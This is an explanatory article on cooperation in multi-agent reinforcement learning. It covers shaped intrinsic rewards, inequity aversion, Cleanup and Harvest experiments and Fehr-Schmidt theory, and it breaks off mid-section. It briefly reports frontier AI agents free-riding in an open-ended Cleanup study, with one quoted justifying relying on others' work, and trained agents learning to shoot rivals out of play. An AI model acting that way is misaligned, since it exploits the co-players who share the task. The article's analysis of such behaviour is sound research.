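# Cooperation from shaped intrinsic rewards, and how it fares against partners without them

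## What is a shaped intrinsic reward, and how does it change a social dilemma?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward in the long run. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at once, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. When their interests only partly overlap, agents that learn from their own reward alone often settle into behavior that leaves them all worse off than they could have been.

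Researchers have tried to get agents to cooperate in social dilemmas by adding a term to their reward, such as a penalty for unequal earnings, a bonus for influencing other agents or a share in what the group earns. In many experiments the agents then cooperate. But a high score in training does not show whether they would keep cooperating once the added term is removed, or with partners that never had it.

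### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward is what the game gives, such as one point for each apple an agent eats. An intrinsic reward is a term that the designer adds to the training signal, and the agent learns from the sum of the two. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call adding such a term reward shaping. They reserve "intrinsic motivation" for terms computed from other agents' rewards, so a bonus computed from other agents' actions is an intrinsic reward only in the wider sense defined above. A shaped agent is one trained with either kind of social term or with a share in others' rewards, and an unshaped partner is a co-player trained without any of these.

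An intrinsic reward is a number inside the learning algorithm, so no apples pass between agents when one receives it. It changes the agent's policy only while the algorithm is still making updates. Once the policy is frozen, meaning the agent no longer learns, removing the reward does not change its behavior. Some designs also need information about the other agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, let every agent observe a decaying running total of every other agent's reward. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, object that agents in realistic settings will often lack this access.

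### What makes a game a social dilemma

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Whatever the partner does, a player earns more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players follow that reasoning, each earns 1 when they could have earned 3.

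The general definition uses four letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff of a lone defector and S the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out the conditions that most later work has kept:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
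- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- Either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, every condition holds, though the third only narrowly (6 against 5). A game with both greed and fear is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A game with only greed is Chicken, where defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating, but mutual defection is the worst outcome. A game with only fear is a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and the risk is cooperating alone. An added reward can turn one of these games into another.

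A table of this sort treats cooperation as a single action. Leibo and colleagues objected that in real dilemmas cooperation stretches over time and is a property of whole policies. They therefore used the table to define a sequential social dilemma, which is a game of many steps. The researcher picks one set of policies that counts as cooperative and another that counts as defecting, plays them against each other, and records the four average long-run returns. If these satisfy the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so the two sets depend on a threshold that the researcher chooses, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge.

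For groups larger than two, Hughes and colleagues replaced the table with a Schelling diagram, which plots what a player would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. A group of cooperators must still do better than a group of defectors, and a cooperator among cooperators must still do better than a cooperator among defectors. A player must also earn more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. This wider definition drops the condition about taking turns, so, as Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out, it includes games whose highest total comes from a group that contains some defectors.

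### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the evidence on shaped agents comes from two games. Both take place on a small grid, usually with five agents, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it and receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow back more slowly, and past a certain level of waste they stop growing. In Hughes and colleagues' version, every episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned the river. Cleaning brings no reward and no direct penalty, but the cleaner has to leave the orchard for the river while the others eat the apples its work made possible. Once a few agents are cleaning, every other agent does better by staying in the orchard.

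In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. In the same paper's version, an empty spot with three or more apples within two squares has a 0.05 probability of regrowing an apple at each step. The probability falls to 0.02 with two apples nearby, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains one point immediately, but the whole group, including that agent, loses the patch for the rest of the episode. Economists would call Cleanup, which requires work, a public goods problem, and Harvest, which requires restraint, a commons problem.

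In both games an agent can also fire a beam at another. In the 2018 version, a hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, so it works as a fine. Other versions have different rules, which matters when comparing scores. The Cleanup variant in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) deducts 1 point for cleaning, which the original does not. In the Harvest of *Gossip Agents* (2026), the beam removes its target from play for a while instead of fining it. According to earlier work that the paper summarises, agents there eventually learn to shoot rivals out of the game, and the apples last because fewer agents are left to eat them. A sustained harvest alone is therefore not evidence that agents are showing restraint.

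*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives a sharper example of the same point, with measured payoffs from another recent version, a two-agent Harvest where agents can stun each other. Two cooperators earn an average of about 0.3 each per step, and two defectors earn about 0.06 each. When a defector is paired with a cooperator, the defector earns about 0.9 and the cooperator, which spends most of its time stunned, earns about −0.01. The paper classifies this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and greed and fear are both present. But the condition about taking turns fails, because two cooperators earn about 0.6 in total while the mixed pair earns about 0.89. The mixed pair's total is about 50% higher, so a researcher who looked only at group totals would rank that pair first.

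Without any added reward, agents do badly in these games. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 purely selfish agents, drawing five for each episode. The mean collective return (the extrinsic reward of the whole group) at the end of training was −9.9 in Cleanup, slightly worse than if the agents had stood still, and 587.6 in HarvestPatch, a variant with its apples in separate patches. Populations whose added reward was directed entirely at others' earnings reached 563.8 in Cleanup and 1,552.7 in HarvestPatch.

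Those figures are old, but researchers still use the games. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) runs its experiments in Cleanup, now part of Melting Pot 2.0, a suite of multi-agent test games. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares inequity-averse agents with plain learners in versions of both games. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) puts current frontier models into open-ended versions and reports that none fully resolves either dilemma. One agent in that study justified its free-riding on the grounds that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

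### What an added reward does to the Prisoner's Dilemma

McKee and colleagues borrow two terms from social psychology. The given matrix is the game's payoff table, and the effective matrix is that table after a player's preferences have transformed it. Reward shaping changes the effective matrix but not the given one. For a game as small as the one above, a reader can calculate the effective matrix by hand.

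An agent that cares about its partner might have a training reward equal to its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's. Against a defector, cooperating gives a reward of 0 + 5*w* and defecting gives 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better when *w* is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + 3*w* and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is better when *w* is above 2/3. The agent therefore cooperates whatever its partner does when *w* is above 2/3.

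The next table shows two such weights, along with a column for an agent penalized for earning more than its partner, at a weight of 0.6. Comparing the first and third rows shows the better reply to a cooperator, and comparing the second and fourth shows the better reply to a defector.

| Outcome | Game pays agent, partner | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | Guilt weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
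| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

At *w* = 0.5 the effective game is Chicken. The agent cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator, roughly the opposite of what most people would want. If two agents with this reward settle into a stable pattern of fixed moves, one cooperates while the other defects and collects 5. Moderate concern for others therefore leads to an unequal split here rather than to moderate cooperation.

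At *w* = 1 the agent weighs both payoffs equally. With two players, this is equivalent to training each agent on the group's average return, the shared reward of prosocial agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, write the reward as (1 − α) times one's own payoff plus α times the partner's, so *w* = α/(1 − α). Their "fully prosocial" agent has α = 0.5, above the 0.4 that this game requires.

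Shaped intrinsic rewards change only the effective matrix. In the given matrix, an agent with *w* = 1 that meets a defector still earns 0, and the defector earns 5. Willis and colleagues make a related complaint about reward shaping in general, that it often leaves unexplained where the additional reward comes from and that a self-interested party might have no reason to adopt it. They propose instead that players sign away real shares of their earnings. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, they find that cooperation becomes dominant when each player keeps less than three quarters of its own reward. The same calculation for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives three fifths. Keeping three fifths and receiving two fifths of the partner's reward is the same ratio as *w* = 2/3, so the incentive to cooperate is identical, but the players' actual earnings differ. When a cooperator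 meets a defector under the contract, the cooperator ends up with 2 and the defector with 3, while under an intrinsic reward they still earn 0 and 5.

Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues took from a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, changes the table differently. With two players, the agent's reward is its own payoff, minus α times any amount by which it trails its partner, minus β times any amount by which it leads. (This α is a different quantity from Peysakhovich and Lerer's.) Hughes and colleagues describe aversion to trailing as envy and aversion to leading as guilt. In games with many steps, the agent compares smoothed totals instead of single payoffs.

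Mutual cooperation and mutual defection give both players equal payoffs, so their values stay at 3 and 1. Defecting on a cooperator now gives 5 − 5β, which falls to 3 when β reaches 0.4. At or above that value, cooperating is at least as good a reply to a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector gives 0 − 5α, which is always less than the 1 from defecting. Guilt has no effect here because it applies only when the agent is ahead, so no choice of weights makes the agent cooperate with a defector. A large enough β therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt by removing greed but not fear.

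A Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and which one the players learn depends on where they start. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p*. With a guilt weight of 0.6 and no envy, cooperating has the higher expected shaped reward once *p* exceeds 1/2. Adding an envy weight of 0.5 raises that threshold to 7/9, because earning less than a defecting partner now lowers the agent's shaped reward further. Envy may still help in a game with a fining beam, since it gives an agent a reason to use the beam. In this table, inequity aversion makes cooperation possible but not certain. A large enough *w* does make it certain, but it also lets any partner exploit the agent.

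Social value orientation, a closely related method, penalises an agent for departing from a target split between its own reward and the average reward of the others. If the target is an even split, the penalty applies to the same two unequal cells.

Rewards based on equality can lower the players' total payoff when they start out unequal. Demir and colleagues give the example of a prisoner whose earlier conviction adds five years to every possible sentence. The equivalent in the game used here is to subtract 5 from each of the partner's payoffs. The partner still faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, since its options keep their order and spacing. But mutual cooperation now pays 3 and −2, a gap of 5, while both players get 0 if the better-off agent cooperates and the partner defects. With a guilt weight of 0.6, the better-off agent always cooperates. The partner always defects, because it is never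 ahead and the guilt term therefore never applies to it. Both end up with 0, which is perfectly equal, but mutual cooperation would have given a higher total.

The effect of a social influence reward cannot be worked out from the payoff table. The reward is a bonus for actions that change what other agents do, so it depends on how the partner responds and not on the payoffs. If the partner always defects, the bonus is zero for either move. If the partner copies the agent's last move, both cooperating and defecting influence it, so the bonus does not inherently favor cooperation. The effect can therefore differ between two games with the same payoff table, or between two partners in the same game, and only an experiment can show what the agent learns.

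### Three tests

Suppose two agents with *w* = 1 train together and cooperate throughout. Each earns 3 from the game, the highest equal payoff a pair can get. This is their self-play score, the return they earn with the partners they trained with. It could mean that the agents have acquired cooperative competence, the ability to reach good joint outcomes with many kinds of partners, or that they cooperate because their training reward made every alternative worse. Three tests help distinguish these explanations.

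One test is to remove the added reward and let learning continue on the extrinsic reward alone. The policy must still be learning, because a frozen policy no longer responds to reward. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is again the better reply to either action, and a learner that tries it will find that it earns more. In a game whose own payoffs make it a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already stable without the added reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a prosocial term makes learning more likely to reach mutual cooperation there. Once both players cooperate, the term is no longer needed and could be removed.

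The main question is whether the added reward helps agents find a policy that they would keep under the game's own rewards, or whether it must keep offsetting the losses from a policy that leaves them worse off. Either could be true in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents in these games meet repeatedly within an episode, so the prospect of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. Hughes and colleagues also argue that inequity aversion helps partly because its penalty arrives at once, while the damage from overharvesting arrives much later, when a learning algorithm has trouble tracing it to its cause. Some of the cooperation might outlast the penalty if slow learning was the main obstacle, but it should not if the main obstacle was the incentives.

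Another test is to replace the partners with ones that have no shaped reward. In the one-shot game, an agent with *w* = 1 then earns 0. A good result would be conditional cooperation, where the agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. It would then earn 3 with a cooperator and 1 with a defector. Du and colleagues similarly write that an agent facing strangers must be able to reciprocate with the like-minded and resist exploitation.

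The remaining test is to count only the reward that comes from the game itself. In the table above, when a defector exploits the agent with *w* = 1, the agent's training reward and the group's total return are both 5 out of a possible 6, so both look good. Only the focal return, which averages the extrinsic return of the agents under test and excludes their unfamiliar co-players, shows that the exploited agent received zero from the game. Reporting only shaped reward or group totals can therefore hide this failure.

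### Partners during training and partners met afterwards

The term "unshaped partner" covers two experimental set-ups, and results from one do not carry over to the other. In some studies, the unshaped agent learns alongside the shaped one from the start. In others, researchers train the shaped agents together, freeze their policies, and later pair them with an unshaped agent.

When an agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 trains beside an unshaped learner, the unshaped learner learns that defecting always earns it more, the guilty agent learns that defecting is its better reply to a defector, and each ends up earning 1. If the guilty agent instead trains beside another guilty agent, the two may settle on mutual cooperation. If one of them then stops learning and is paired with a defector, it keeps cooperating and earns 0 while the defector earns 5. The agent has the same reward and meets the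 same type of partner in both cases, but only in the first can it still learn when they meet. An agent with a guilt weight of *w* = 1 earns 0 in either case.

When agents train together, the partner also learns from the shaped agent's behavior. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's two-player matrix Stag Hunt, hunting together had a payoff of 2, and foraging had a payoff of 1 whatever the partner did. Making just one of the two learners prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, because the selfish partner learned to hunt when the prosocial one kept hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that an agent does better to play selfishly if its partner adapts too little. They also warn that in a social dilemma, as opposed to a Stag Hunt, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

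A low score with partners met afterwards is harder to interpret. The shaped agent may have been too generous to a defector, or it may have responded badly to behaviour unlike any it had seen. Errors of the opposite kind matter too. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) notes that agents that fail to generalise to new partners can miss a chance to cooperate. McKee and colleagues describe one form of the problem in groups that all share reward, where some members end up doing the communal work and keep doing it even when the group's make-up changes radically between episodes. This is probably better described as habit than generosity, because nothing about the partners affects it.

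As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose exposing agents to sufficiently varied behaviour during training. This complicates the test a little, because defectors are not an unfamiliar kind of partner to an agent that has already trained against them. A fair comparison between shaped agents therefore requires reporting who was in the training group.

### Reward shaping and opponent shaping

In this literature, "shaping" can also refer to opponent shaping, which means steering another agent's learning. An opponent-shaping agent can keep the game's own payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0 in the example here) as its objective and cooperate today only because doing so will push the partner's next updates towards cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer contrast their approach, which changes the reward function, with one that changes the agent's model of its environment to include other agents' learning. One such method,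 Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), builds the partner's learning process into the agent's objective.

The boundary can look blurred, partly because authors sort methods differently. Du and colleagues group social influence rewards with LOLA because all of these methods have agents consider how their actions will affect what others do later. By mechanism, though, a social influence reward is still reward shaping, because a designer has added a term to the game's own reward.

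A shaped agent can also change what its partner learns without modeling the partner, as the Stag Hunt result shows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this side effect hurts the shaped agent. If it cooperates unconditionally, its partner receives a reward of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating each round, so a partner that learns from its own reward will learn to defect.

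## How does inequity aversion produce cooperation, and how many agents must have it?

Inequity aversion consists of two penalties, guilt for earning more than others and envy for earning less. In Cleanup, guilt got agents to clean the river, but only when most or all of the group had it. In Harvest, a single envious agent in a group of five kept the apples growing by fining the agents that overpicked. Both results come from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), whose paper first circulated as *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*.

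### From one payoff to a running comparison

For a group of any size, the utility that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999 is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the player's own payoff, n is the number of players, and each sum runs over the other n − 1 players. The envy weight α multiplies the average amount by which others are ahead, and the guilt weight β multiplies the average amount by which they are behind. With two players and β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw away a dollar to shrink the lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible and kept β below 1. They set no upper limit on α but assumed it is at least as large as β, since people seem to mind being behind more than being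 ahead.

The formula uses only payoffs, so a player who is behind because of bad luck counts the same as one who is behind because it did all the work.

In a one-shot game, all payoffs arrive together. In Harvest, one agent might eat an apple at step 40 and another at step 45. Comparing their rewards step by step would produce guilt and then envy between two agents that earn the same amount. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time, which they call smoothed rewards or traces. In the notation of Demir and colleagues, who use the same method, agent i's trace at step t is

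eᵢ(t) = γ · λ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

and its training reward is

r̂ᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

where rᵢ(t) is the extrinsic reward at that step and N is the number of agents. The discount factor γ is the rate at which the learning algorithm marks down future rewards, and λ is a separate decay rate chosen by the designer. Every trace starts at zero.

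With the values that Demir and colleagues use, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a trace keeps about 89% of its value from one step to the next, so an apple's contribution halves every six steps. An agent with this reward therefore compares recent earnings. Anything earned 50 steps ago has almost no effect on the comparison, though an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

The trace also changes the effect of the weights. An apple stays in the trace for many steps, and the agent is penalized for it at each one. With this decay, the penalties add up to about 9.2 times the first. An agent with β = 0.05 that eats one apple while nobody else eats therefore incurs a total guilt penalty of about 0.46, against a reward of 1 for the apple. If λ were 0.975 instead, the total would be about 1.4, more than the apple's reward. So β = 0.05 in a grid game isn't a tenth as strong as β = 0.5 in an economics experiment, and two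 studies with the same β can impose quite different amounts of guilt if their decay rates differ.

### What five agents learned

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with a learning algorithm called asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. When an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes that action more likely. Each agent saw a 15-by-15 window around itself and learned from 24 copies of the game running in parallel. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got the best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

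In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents came to have two members who consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. The group's return was much higher than that of ordinary A3C agents, but envy did not produce this improvement.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each penalty encourages an agent to try. A guilty agent that is ahead can shrink its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples for others to eat. An envious agent can fine agents that are ahead of it, but the fines don't make cleaning more attractive to them.

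In Harvest, which calls for restraint, the results were reversed. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, the group did only slightly better than ordinary A3C agents. The penalty there depends on where the remaining apples are, which changes quickly, so it is a noisy signal of who is overpicking. Envy improved results much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they pulled ahead, which was mostly when they were overpicking, and they learned to hold back.

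Each time a fine hits, the shooter and the target together lose the value of 51 apples from the group's total. Hughes and colleagues describe cooperation in Harvest as grossly inefficient for this reason. The number of apples eaten rose far more than the collective return did. Counting only the apples eaten, or only how long the apples lasted, would miss most of the loss.

The envy penalty also doesn't depend on whether the target did anything wrong. Under the decay rate above, a fined agent's trace drops by 50 and needs about 34 steps to climb back to within a point of where it would have been. For most of that time, the shooter has no reason to envy it. Firing takes a point from the shooter, which leaves it further behind everyone else, so fining raises its shaped reward only if the target has a real lead. But that reward can rise even if the target never changes its behavior. Fining in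 Harvest discourages overpicking because the agents that overpick are usually ahead.

The four other agents in that experiment were unshaped partners in the sense used here, and the group still cooperated. But they were learning throughout, and the fines reduced their extrinsic reward, so each had a selfish reason to change. A frozen policy trained without such an enforcer would have kept picking despite the fines. The paper's measures (collective return, equality, sustainability and waste cleaned) all describe the group, so they don't show how much the enforcer itself earned from the game.

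Three smaller two-player games in the same paper isolate the two preferences. The players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, all the apples start in the left room, and the left player can send those it hasn't eaten to the right. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish ones, though this could only lower their own extrinsic return. In another, the left room starts with twice as many apples, and the right player can destroy whatever the left player hasn't yet collected. Envious agents did so, though it could not raise their own extrinsic return. In both games, the agents acted without the other player having done anything to reward or punish.

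### Timing and critical mass

Hughes and colleagues claim that inequity aversion helps partly because its penalty arrives well before the damage does. They tested this by giving agents the same penalty later. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest.

This is good evidence that the timing of the penalty matters, but weaker evidence that the penalty works mainly as an early warning. Any reward is harder to learn from when it arrives late, so delaying the penalty would also have stopped agents from cooperating if it had worked purely by making defection unprofitable.

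A short model in the paper's appendix helps explain why guilt favors cooperation only when enough agents cooperate. Suppose a defector earns d in the short run and a cooperator earns c, with d > c. If x of the N agents cooperate, the average reward is d − (d − c)x/N, so a defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)x/N. A guilt penalty of strength b subtracts b times that lead from the defector's reward. A cooperator is never ahead of the average, so it receives no penalty. Cooperating therefore gives the higher shaped reward when x/N is greater than 1/b.

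Hughes and colleagues say only that cooperation can sustain itself in some region, but the threshold follows from their formula. When b is 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating, and when b is 1 or less, no number of cooperators is enough. Other cooperators are needed because a defector surrounded by defectors isn't ahead of anyone, so it incurs no guilt penalty. b corresponds to β after the penalty has accumulated over many steps, so it can be above 1 even when β is 0.05. According to the paper, early learning in Cleanup happens to produce several cooperators at once, while early learning in Harvest produces defectors.

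Envy, by contrast, requires defectors at the start, because a policing agent needs someone to fine. The paper gives two reasons why the fines might fall mainly on defectors. In Harvest, agents that stay away from the enforcer may also be leaving apples alone. Enforcers also have a reason not to fine each other, because the target can retaliate. Both are assumptions in the model, which the paper offers as plausible explanations of the Harvest result.

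### How many selfish players end cooperation?

Fehr and Schmidt worked out an exact answer for a simpler game related to Cleanup. Each of n players has some money, and they all decide simultaneously how much of it to put into a common project. Every dollar contributed pays *a* dollars to each player, including those who gave nothing. Because *a* is between 1/n and 1, each contribution loses money for the contributor but makes money for the group as a whole.

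A player with *a* + β below 1 is a free rider, who contributes nothing whatever the others do because guilt is too weak to offset the loss from contributing. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if a group of n players has k free riders and k/(n − 1) is greater than *a*/2, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute zero, including players who would gladly have contributed in a group of their own kind. (An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice.)

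For five players, the condition becomes k > 2*a*. If each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every player, a single free rider is enough to end all contributions. Since *a* is always below 1, two free riders are enough in any five-player game of this type. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from bargaining experiments that about 40% of people have a β of 0.6. In a game with *a* = 0.5, only about 1% of randomly drawn groups of five would then contain no free rider. In the public-goods experiments they collected, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round.

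Envy causes the collapse. A contributor who stops contributing keeps more money and closes the gap with the free riders, but pulls ahead of the remaining contributors. To keep contributing, the player must feel enough guilt about pulling ahead to outweigh both gains. Each row of the table gives a player's utility from contributing everything or nothing when the other four players are a mix of free riders and full contributors, with *a* = 0.8, an endowment of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.6.

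| Free riders among the other four | Withhold | Contribute, no envy | Contribute, envy weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With envy, the player tolerates one free rider but stops contributing when there are two. Without envy, it keeps contributing alongside two free riders, who each earn 3.4 while it earns 2.4. Fehr and Schmidt's theorem excludes this case by assuming that envy is at least as strong as guilt. The guilt-only agents in the appendix model from Hughes and colleagues don't satisfy that assumption, so a group containing them can keep producing the public good despite free riders, with the guilt-only agents earning less than the free riders.

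Fehr and Schmidt find that when players can punish each other after seeing the contributions, one suitable player may be enough to make everyone contribute in full. This enforcer needs *a* + β of at least 1, so that it is willing to contribute when the others do, and enough envy to make punishing worthwhile. If taking a dollar from someone costs the punisher c dollars, a lone enforcer needs c to be below α/((n − 1)(1 + α)). With five players and α = 5, that limit is about 0.21. In Harvest, a player gives up 1 point to remove 50 with the beam, or 0.02 per point removed, which is well below the limit.

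Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium only partly matches the lone enforcer in Harvest. An envious agent with little or no guilt may not meet the condition on *a* + β. In the equilibrium, the threat of a fine is also enough, so nobody is fined. Agents that learn by trial and error can't read the enforcer's intentions, so they have to be fined before they stop doing what provokes the fines, and that probably accounts for some of the lost return.

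### Why would guilty agents be exploitable?

Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that a guilty population had to be homogeneous for cooperation to emerge. In the same discussion they give a looser requirement, that guilty agents had to make up a large proportion of the group, but they don't specify an exact share.

This seems to conflict with the two-player payoff analysis, in which an inequity-averse agent does better by defecting against a defector. Fehr and Schmidt likewise find that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma if only one player has enough guilt. If the players move in turn, an inequity-averse second player will match the first player's move, which is conditional cooperation. These results don't explain why agents that learned from this kind of reward would end up exploited.

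It isn't certain that selfish agents exploited guilty ones in mixed groups. A mixed group could have a poor collective return because guilty agents kept cleaning while selfish ones ate, which would be exploitation. Guilty agents could also have stopped cleaning because selfish ones took the apples, which would be self-protection and roughly what the two-player analysis predicts. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate extrinsic returns for the guilty and selfish agents. The need for a homogeneous population shows that guilt in some agents doesn't make their selfish partners cooperate, but it doesn't show that the guilty agents are exploited.

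If the guilty agents were exploited, a few explanations are possible. All are inferences, since Hughes and colleagues didn't run an experiment that distinguishes between them.

One is guilt towards the other cleaners, which the two-player analysis leaves out because it has no third party. In a group of five, a cleaner that leaves for the orchard may catch up with the free riders, but it also pulls ahead of whoever is still at the river, and the guilt penalty applies to that lead. In the table above, this penalty keeps a player without envy contributing alongside two free riders.

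Another is that Cleanup differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma when nobody else cooperates. If no agent cleans, no apples grow and everyone gets nothing, so a lone cleaner that manages to eat a few apples is still better off. This makes Cleanup closer to Chicken, where cooperating with a defector is better than defecting too. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of purely selfish agents in Cleanup, and in all ten runs one agent ended up cleaning while the other free rode. An agent can therefore clean for a free rider without having any guilt.

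It is also possible that the policies couldn't tell partners apart. The agents could see everyone's traces, but a trace shows an agent's recent earnings, not how it got them. In an all-guilty group, an agent with a high trace might be one that isn't cleaning at the moment, and nothing in training would reward treating it as a cheat. The button games also suggest this, since guilty agents gave apples to a partner who had done nothing for them. Being unable to tell partners apart would be a serious problem for frozen policies that meet selfish strangers after training. The explanation is less convincing for mixed groups that learn together, because a guilty agent has plenty of time to find out that cleaning doesn't benefit it. The other two explanations seem more likely for those groups.

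Only two of the five agents in Cleanup did the cleaning, so it isn't obvious why the other three had to be guilty as well. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, inequity aversion reduced inequality mainly by getting the free rider to leave some apples for its partner, and much less by getting agents to clean more. If the same happened in groups of five, guilt in the agents that didn't clean would have made cleaning worthwhile for those that did, whereas selfish non-cleaners would have eaten the apples before the cleaners got back.

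### Agents with unequal roles

Treating unequal earnings as a sign of unequal conduct makes some sense when all agents are identical. In 2026, Demir and colleagues experimented with agents that differed. In one version of Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. All ten learned by deep Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Agents could also zap each other, removing the target from the game for 25 steps.

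Plain inequity aversion, with α = 3 and β = 0.05, did badly here. The low earners fell behind, received a heavy envy penalty, and learned to stop moving. The high earners then collected the remaining apples, which lasted well into the episode, so they scored well on sustainability even though half the group did nothing. With social value orientation, a related method that penalizes departures from a target split, the low earners stayed active but zapped the high earners because this narrowed the gap.

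They also used Coins, a two-player game in which each agent has its own color of coin. An agent gains from any coin it picks up, but if the coin is its partner's color, the partner loses more than the agent gains. Without an added reward, two agents with unequal earnings picked up every coin and ended with an average return of zero. Inequity aversion brought some cooperation, though the higher-earning agent still took its partner's coins.

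The proposed fix rescales each agent's trace e to (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min), where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values that agent's trace has reached so far. In the example of the prisoner with an earlier conviction, mutual cooperation puts both players at 0.67 of their own range, so neither feels guilt or envy about the five-year difference. The method also gives each type of agent its own multiplier on the penalties. Agents no longer need to observe everyone's earnings, because each keeps estimates of the others' traces and updates them through the agents it can see.

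With these changes, both agents in Coins collected only their own coins, and both types in Harvest kept gathering apples with less zapping. In another version of Harvest, where half the agents had a wider zapping beam, plain inequity aversion improved on selfish learning but widened the gap between the two types, and the new method closed that gap. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers chose the multipliers by hand for each role, while plain inequity aversion used one pair of weights for all agents. Some of the improvement may come from that extra freedom rather than the new definition of fairness.

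All agents in a run used the same method, so none of these experiments paired shaped agents with unshaped partners. Measuring each agent against its own range might hide exploitation. If free riders have kept an agent poor for the whole episode, its highest trace so far will be low, so a few apples will put it near the top of its range and the formula will treat it as doing well. Whether this happens in practice is untested.

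### Adding altruism to fairness

Wei and colleagues combine a concern for equality with a direct share in the partner's reward. Their manuscript has a 2022 conference header but appeared online only in July 2026, so the experiments are probably older than the posting date suggests. For two agents, the training objective is

u = (s · R_self^ρ + (1 − s) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

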